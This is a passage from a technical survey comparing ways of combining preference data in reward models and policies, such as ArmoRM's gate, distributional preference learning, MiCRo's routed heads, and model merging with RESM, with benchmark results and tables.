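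The model still applies weights when it combines the 19 scores. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and produces positive weights that add up to 1, and the final reward is the weighted sum of the scores. Suppose an answer to a risky question scores 0.1 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, while a refusal scores 1.0 and 0.2. If only these two scores count, the refusal gets the higher reward whenever the gate gives safety more than about 44% of the weight.

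Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million comparisons pooled from ten preference datasets. They list the datasets' sizes but mention no other weighting. By size, UltraFeedback supplies about 34% of the comparisons, HH-RLHF 16% and PKU-SafeRLHF about 3%. Where these sources disagree about similar prompts, each source's share of the comparisons on those prompts helps determine how much weight the gate gives safety.

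ArmoRM handles length more directly. Most of its scores rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Changing the shares of sources that all favour longer responses can't remove that correlation. But aiming for zero correlation is also a choice, since longer answers are sometimes better.

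ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from. It gained about 12 points on harder chat and 11 on reasoning, and lost 2.5 on ordinary chat. The new layer and the gate also learned from extra data, including mathematics and code. Without a plain reward model trained on the same data, or a version with fixed weights, we can't tell how much of the gain came from keeping the ratings apart.

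### Scoring a response with a spread of values

A developer can only keep separate scores if they know which standard each label reflects. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning for cases where nobody recorded that information. The method gives each response a range of possible values instead of a single score, and a wide range indicates disagreement.

In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. The probability that people prefer a to b is

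Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the observed labels as likely as possible under this formula. A second version, the categorical model, spreads probability over a fixed set of values, so it can represent two opposed camps.

The researchers trained both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data and an even combination of the two. They measured how much of the variation in value was explained by the text of a response, and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the simpler version, the text explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the combination. The method detected the conflict without any information about which source each label came from.

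They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The jailbreak rate is the fraction of these prompts for which a model scored the harmful response above a safe one. In the risk-averse versions, a response's score is the value at the bottom 1% of its range.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
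| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range didn't help by itself. Both new models did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one when ranked by their average values, and the improvement came from the cautious scoring rule. The researchers didn't train policies with these models.

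The share of the data from each group still matters, but the developer's choice of percentile determines how large that share must be for the group to block a response. Suppose a fraction p of the labels come from people who find a response terrible, and the categorical model recovers their view exactly. Scoring by the bottom 1% lets these people block the response once p exceeds 1%, while scoring by the median lets them block it only once p exceeds 50%.

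The rule also penalises anything people disagree about, whether or not it is harmful. Arena voters dislike refusals and HH-RLHF labels often favour them, so in a mixture of the two a refusal might also have a wide range, and cautious scoring could lower its score. The range also depends partly on the model's assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that labels alone can't always separate populations with different values, so labels can't fully determine how much those populations disagree.

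### MiCRo learns several reward models and routes between them

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, also start from unlabelled disagreement, but their method learns several complete sets of preferences. It attaches K scoring layers, called heads, to a frozen reward model. The predicted probability that people prefer one response is

f₁(x)σ(d₁) + f₂(x)σ(d₂) + … + f_K(x)σ(d_K)

where d_k is the score gap according to head k. The weights f_k(x) depend on the prompt and add up to 1. An extra term in the loss pulls them towards equality so that no head takes over.

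The paper proves that a single Bradley–Terry model has an unavoidable error when groups disagree. For the earlier pair of sources, where 90% and 20% of labels favour response A, the lower bound at equal shares is 0.245, and the actual excess loss is 0.28. But no model given only the text can remove this error, however many heads it has. At equal shares, 55% of the pooled labels favour A, so the best prediction for the pair is 55%. Extra heads help with such a pair only if something other than the text indicates whose preferences apply.

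MiCRo therefore has a second stage, which retrains the network that sets the weights (the router) on comparisons that come with a written context, such as a request for clear, easy-to-follow instructions. For each comparison, the method multiplies each head's weight by exp(−loss/τ), rescales the weights, and trains the router to reproduce them. This rule gives more weight to the head that predicts best, unlike AutoMixAlign, which gives more to the source that lags. With τ at 0.001, a loss lower by 0.01 raises a head's weight by a factor of about 22,000 relative to another head's, so the router learns to put nearly all the weight on one head at a time. This stage used only 50 comparisons per attribute.

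The table shows average accuracy for a model with three billion parameters. HelpSteer2 has five rated attributes, and RPR has nine, including clarity, creativity and humour.

| Training data | Test data | Single reward model | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| Large pool of public datasets | RPR | 80.0% | 81.0% |

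The 16-point gain comes from data in which many labels conflict by design. The researchers made a separate comparison for each attribute and removed pairs where all the attributes agreed, so the same two responses could appear with opposite labels. The single model trained on RPR got only 33% of the scientific rigour comparisons right, well below chance. With ordinary pooled public data, MiCRo's advantage was one point.

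The heads separated conflicting preferences. One got 100% of the clarity comparisons right and 33% of the creativity ones, while another got 28% and 90%. But training doesn't label the heads, so someone has to test each one to learn which preferences it captures. Shen, Yao and colleagues warn that a head could encode harmful preferences and suggest switching off any that do badly on safety data. If a user gives no context, the router has to set the weights using what it learned from the prompts in the pooled data, so the proportions of the sources matter again.

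### Is merging better than mixing?

Developers can also keep sources apart until after the policies are trained. They train one policy per source from the same starting model and then merge the policies, in the simplest case by averaging their parameters:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₖθₖ

A merging weight isn't the same as a share of the data. In the first two-source example, with source 1 at 40%, pooling the data favoured response B, but averaging the specialists' score gaps favoured A. Averaging neural networks' parameters only approximates averaging their outputs, so the results of merging and pooling could differ more.

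Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared mixing with merging in a paper that has the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, as the 2024 study by Aakanksha and colleagues. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups by whether their labels measured helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, or helpfulness combined with one of the other two. They then used DPO to train one specialist per group and merged the specialists. They compared this approach with training one policy on a mixture of the data.

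The table shows some of the methods. Each figure is the average of the percentage gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness over the starting model.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing, best of three fixed ratios | 3.85% | 0.18% |
| Mixing, data selected with ArmoRM | 7.68% | 1.21% |
| Mixing, data selected to limit conflict (Hummer) | 10.16% | 1.53% |
| Merging, plain average | 7.39% | 0.04% |
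| Merging, TSVM | 13.00% | 2.45% |
| Merging, RESM | 14.97% | 3.36% |

TSVM breaks each specialist's parameter changes into separate directions and reduces the overlap between them. RESM, the researchers' own method, also reweights the specialists within each layer. Of 13 merging methods, only these two beat the best mixing method on both models. A plain average did worse than Hummer on both. In the AutoMixAlign experiments, averaging specialists beat pooling by 0.5 to 4.3 points but always scored lower than AutoMixAlign.

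The mixing baseline with fixed ratios got much less tuning than the specialists. Yang, Jin and colleagues tried one part honesty and harmlessness data to 5, 10 or 20 parts helpfulness data, and reported the best, usually 1 to 10. Honesty and harmlessness data therefore made up about 17%, 9% or 5% of the mix, and they never tested anything near an even split. For the specialists, they searched over four values of β and two learning rates and kept the best models, but they describe no such search for the mixed policies. The results suggest that merging is an alternative worth trying, but they don't show that it beats a well-tuned mixture.

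The size of RESM's lead over Hummer also depends on one test, OR-Bench, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. OR-Bench makes up half of the harmlessness score, and harmlessness accounts for more than three-quarters of RESM's total gain on Llama 3. RESM raised the OR-Bench score from 27 to 69, compared with 50 for Hummer. On SALAD-Bench, which measures safe responses, RESM lowered the score from 91.2 to 89.9, while Hummer raised it to 92.1. Fewer needless refusals are an improvement, but if harmlessness meant only the SALAD-Bench score, RESM's lead would shrink from 4.8 points to 0.4.

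Merging models can also involve a choice of data proportions. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports experiments with policies trained by imitation to answer either with or without a written chain of reasoning. When one specialist dominated, the merged model used that specialist's style whatever the prompt asked for. Merging policies that had each trained on a 70/30 mixture of the two styles preserved the distinction better. *CoMerge* (2026) describes a merging method that trains on preference data. Changing the proportions of its three datasets mostly moved the average score by about one point or less, but replacing the first dataset entirely lowered a Gemma model's score by 4.5 points.

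### What can a developer change after training?

| Design | What replaces the proportions | Can a developer read it? | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | A threshold and prompt tags | Yes | Edit the rule |
| ArmoRM | The gate's weights | Yes, for each prompt | Override or retrain the gate |
| Distributional preference learning | A percentile | Yes | Pick another |
| MiCRo | The router's weights | Yes, but the heads have no names | Supply context or retrain the router |
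| Weighted average of policies | Merging weights | Yes | Average again |
| RESM | The size of parameter changes | Not as a statement of priorities | Alter the algorithm |

Llama 2's threshold, the percentile and simple merging weights make the choice of proportions visible and easy to adjust. ArmoRM and MiCRo mostly leave the choice to a network that learns from data, although a developer can inspect and override the weights. RESM hides the choice, because it gives a specialist more weight in layers where its largest parameter changes are bigger, and the size of those changes has no clear connection to how much the specialist's source should matter.

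Adjusting a reward model's rule takes little compute, but changing a policy already trained with the old rule requires another PPO run, which takes a lot. Only merging lets a developer change the finished policy without more training.

Merging weights are also a poor guide to the balance they produce. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) reports that using a person's stated priorities as merging weights rarely satisfies those priorities best, because the best weights depend on the prompt. For one set of priorities, choosing the best weights for each prompt raised the combined reward by 7.3% on an assistant dataset and 19.2% on a summarisation dataset. These weights were chosen after the rewards were known, so the gains are the most that one set of weights per prompt could achieve, though weights that also vary between a model's layers could do better.

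How much any of these settings can affect the results depends on the task. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) compared the rankings of separate reward models. On dialogue, the rankings systematically disagreed, so improving one objective usually made another worse. On summarisation, the rankings from two of the models were almost independent, and even training a separate policy for each balance of priorities changed the results only slightly.
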